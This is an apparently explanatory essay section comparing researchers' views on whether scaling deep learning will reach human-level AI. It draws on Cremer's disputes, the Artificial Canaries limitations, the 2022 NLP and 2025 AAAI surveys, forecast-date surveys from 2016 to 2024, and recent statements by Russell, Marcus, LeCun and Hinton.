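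Few interviewees took a firm stance, and they differed mostly in how much probability they gave to each outcome. One optimist argued that extreme confidence was a mistake. Some reasonable accounts of AI progress give HLMI a 50 percent chance within ten years. Anyone who puts that chance at 0.1 percent can give those accounts a combined weight of at most 0.2 percent (0.001/0.5), so they must be at least 99.8 percent sure that all of them are wrong. Yet people who give such low odds usually agree that long-range progress is very uncertain. The argument applies equally to someone certain that scaling will succeed.

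Cremer identified five scientific questions on which optimists and pessimists drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Several of Ford's interviewees had raised related points in 2018.

| Dispute | Question | Related point in Ford's book |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | Do present networks form abstract concepts effectively? | Hassabis |
| Generalisation | Does the way networks handle new examples justify optimism? | Bengio, Marcus |
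| Explanatory models | Can deep learning build compact causal models of the world, and does it need to? | Pearl, Tenenbaum |
| Emergence of planning | Will networks learn long-term planning if their training environments are complex enough? | Brooks |
| Intervention | Does a system have to act in the world to learn enough about it, and can deep learning support this? | Bengio |

Suppose a network correctly labels thousands of photographs it has never seen. An optimist would be impressed that it learned to do this without any human knowledge of what the objects look like. A pessimist such as Marcus would answer that the new photographs resemble those it was trained on, and that the real test is a case unlike anything in the training data. Testing the network on more photographs of the same kind wouldn't settle the argument, but an experiment with agreed rules about what counts as unfamiliar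 might. Cremer hoped the two sides would design such experiments together.

### Three of the limitations today

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) turned the limitations into milestones and mapped which ones might depend on others. Cremer and Whittlestone were looking for "canaries", milestones that would give early warning of rapid progress because many other abilities depend on them. With their map, readers can check some of the limitations against what has happened since.

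Grammar is the easiest case. One of the 40 limitations was that deep learning couldn't construct and analyse sentences well enough according to grammatical rules. The part about constructing sentences is plainly out of date. Even the earliest large language models could write coherent stories, according to a report on the future of AI research by AAAI (2025), the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled.

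Variable binding is harder to judge. It means keeping a role separate from what fills it, so that one rule covers new cases. Someone who reads "the dax gave the wug a blicket" knows who received the blicket without knowing what any of the three nouns mean. Current language models can answer questions like this, and they have improved greatly at mathematics, which uses variables constantly. But correct answers don't show whether a network has learned a general mechanism or very many overlapping patterns. Marcus could still ask for proof of a general mechanism, though an engineer might not care which of the two the network has learned.

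The third limitation, inflexible memory, has only a partial remedy. Cremer and Whittlestone wanted systems that could store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information came in. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Engineers work around this with retrieval, in which a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use a fact from that morning's news, but what it learned in training stays the same. Its answers also depend on the quality of the documents, and AAAI warns that a system searching the whole web may treat satire as fact.

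On the map, grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory all depend on variable binding, but the first two have advanced much further than memory. Memory may also need something else, or networks may have learned good grammar in a way that the map leaves out. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves to illustrate their method, and called it "far from definitive".

### What language researchers believed in 2022

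*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about five months before ChatGPT.

Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed how many of the field's active authors would agree. One statement was that, given all the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. The table gives the results for this statement and three others.

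| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP researchers should make more use of insights from other relevant sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | 49% |

The gap of 30 percentage points on the first statement was the largest in the survey. The guesses are approximate, since respondents chose from five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and Michael and colleagues counted each choice as the middle of its range. But rounding can't explain so large a gap. Respondents' guess about language understanding was almost exactly right, so they weren't generally poor at judging their colleagues' views. They overestimated support for scaling, perhaps because its supporters were more prominent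 in public discussion. That is also a reason for caution about the interviews of 2016 to 2018, since editors mostly chose well-known people.

A respondent who expected scaling to solve all but one important problem should have disagreed with the statement. But respondents could assume far more computing power than anyone had in 2022, so a shortage of affordable computers over the next few years was no reason to disagree.

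Disagreement also doesn't imply support for symbolic AI. Only 51 percent agreed that some important problems would require strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems or a universal grammar. Since 83 percent doubted that existing techniques would be enough and 49 percent doubted that expert-designed structure was necessary, at least about 32 percent doubted both. The figure is approximate because Michael and colleagues left out people who didn't take a side, whose number varied by question. The respondents who doubted both were close to the second position, though they may have been thinking of better data or new kinds of task rather than new networks.

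The survey was about NLP and didn't ask whether scaling would lead to human-level AI. However, 57 percent of respondents agreed with a separate statement that recent large-scale models were significant steps toward AGI. Since only 17 percent thought existing techniques would solve practically every language problem, many respondents must have believed that scaling was real progress toward AGI but would leave important work undone.

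The results cover 327 people, about 5 percent of those who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of the respondents, 58 percent were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the main NLP association, and 73 percent worked in universities. Among academics, 82 percent thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of respondents from industry. Since companies were training the largest models, a sample with more industry researchers might have been more favorable to scaling. Still, no demographic group differed very strongly from the other respondents on any question.

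### The AAAI survey of 2025

AAAI published its report in March 2025. The association's president, Francesca Rossi, had chosen a panel of 24 researchers to write it, including Brooks, Etzioni and Russell, who also appear in Ford's book. AAAI also surveyed its wider community and received 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents were in universities and a fifth in corporate research. Roughly half were in North America, and about 20 percent were students.

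One question was how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The headline mentions only language models, but the question covered all current approaches. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* describes it as a question about adding computing power and data to current models. Someone who doubted language models but had confidence in reinforcement learning for robots might answer the two paraphrases differently.

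Press reports apply the 76 percent to all 475 respondents, but fewer people may have answered the question. The survey let people choose which themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55 percent (about 260 people) chose reasoning, and 31 percent (about 150) chose AI with a physical body. If AGI was also an optional theme, the result describes only people interested enough to choose it.

"Unlikely" isn't a strong claim, either, because someone who gave scaling a 40 percent chance of leading to AGI could have chosen that answer and still considered scaling the most promising single route.

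Answers to the reasoning questions hint at what respondents wanted instead. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8 percent of those who answered said at least half. That is much more support for the third position than Ford found among deep learning researchers. But that is about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey, and 79 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions said the subject was relevant to their own research. AAAI also has a long tradition of work on logic and planning, so its community probably includes more supporters of symbolic AI than the machine learning conferences sampled in 2016.

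The percentages are hard to interpret. If a neural network solves a problem by writing a program and running it, nobody can say what fraction of the solution is symbolic. Some respondents may have counted such systems as half symbolic, while others may have wanted something closer to the hybrids that Marcus and Tenenbaum described.

People can also doubt scaling while believing the field has most of what it needs. The chapter on embodied AI, led by Alan Mackworth, says researchers can't yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks but may have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks. On that view, the missing step might be a way to combine them.

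### What "current approaches" meant

The phrase "current approaches" covered far more in 2025 than it would have in 2016. Then, it would have suggested networks that learned a single task from labelled examples, recurrent networks for text, and reinforcement learning for games. AAAI's 2025 report describes large models trained on huge amounts of text, then adjusted with feedback from thousands of people. These models could retrieve documents and use calculators, databases and formal planning programs. The report also mentions "large reasoning models", which were still new when the survey took place.

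A researcher who said in 2016 that "current approaches won't be enough" was therefore rejecting different methods from one who said it in 2025. The methods of 2025 could have satisfied someone who doubted the earlier ones because they needed labeled data, but probably not someone who wanted built-in causal models.

The changing meaning of "current approaches" also makes the answer hard to prove wrong, because any new idea that works becomes a current approach. If researchers reached AGI by adding one useful technique each year, a majority could correctly say every year, until the last technique was added, that existing techniques were insufficient. Progress since 2016 is therefore compatible with continued doubt about scaling.

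In the October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, 52 percent said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough. That is well below the 76 percent who doubted scaling in the AAAI survey, but it may not mean that confidence in existing methods grew, because the two polls asked different questions and reached different people. A researcher who expected AGI to come from several modest techniques could doubt scaling and still see no need for a fundamental breakthrough.

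### How the expected dates moved

Most of these researchers doubted scaling, but forecasts for HLMI moved earlier. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast in each survey reached a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Grace and her colleagues ran the surveys from 2016 to 2023.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
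| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys, which is the obvious explanation, though the surveys didn't test it.

*Expert Opinions*, part of an online textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, quotes AI Impacts as saying that the expected time to human-level performance fell by "1–5 decades" after the 2022 survey. The range is wide because it covers two separate questions, and the forecast for one of them, full automation of labour, moved earlier by 48 years.

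As in 2016, a researcher who predicted an early date for human-level AI wasn't necessarily confident in scaling. They might have expected the money and people going into AI to help the field find its missing ideas sooner. The AAAI survey took place at around the same time as the December 2024 survey, so early dates and doubts about scaling were probably both common, although the samples differed.

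### The interviewees of 2018

Several of Ford's interviewees have since spoken about the same questions. Russell told New Scientist in 2025 that huge investments in scaling, without a comparable effort to understand the results, had "always seemed to me to be misplaced". TechSpot's article presents this as doubt that scaling will work, but Russell was also objecting to building systems that nobody understands, which he could do even if scaling succeeded.

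Marcus has kept his position. In a September 2025 essay for the New York Times, he argued that making language models larger wouldn't produce general intelligence, and that researchers should draw more on cognitive science, including explicit models of the world and some built-in knowledge. He had called for much the same things in his interview with Ford. Language models improved far more between the two statements than most critics expected, but he regards their remaining errors as signs of the problem he originally described.

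LeCun has also held to his 2018 view that machines need to learn how the world works by watching it. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, formerly Facebook, to start a company that would build systems able to understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. He doesn't think language models can replace learning by observation, because text describes only a small part of what a baby or an animal learns by looking.

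Hinton has changed his mind the most. In August 2025 he said that he used to expect AGI to take 30 to 50 years, but now thought it would probably arrive within five to 20. He also distrusted backpropagation in 2017. By 2023 he still thought the brain probably learned differently, but he had begun to suspect that backpropagation was the better method.
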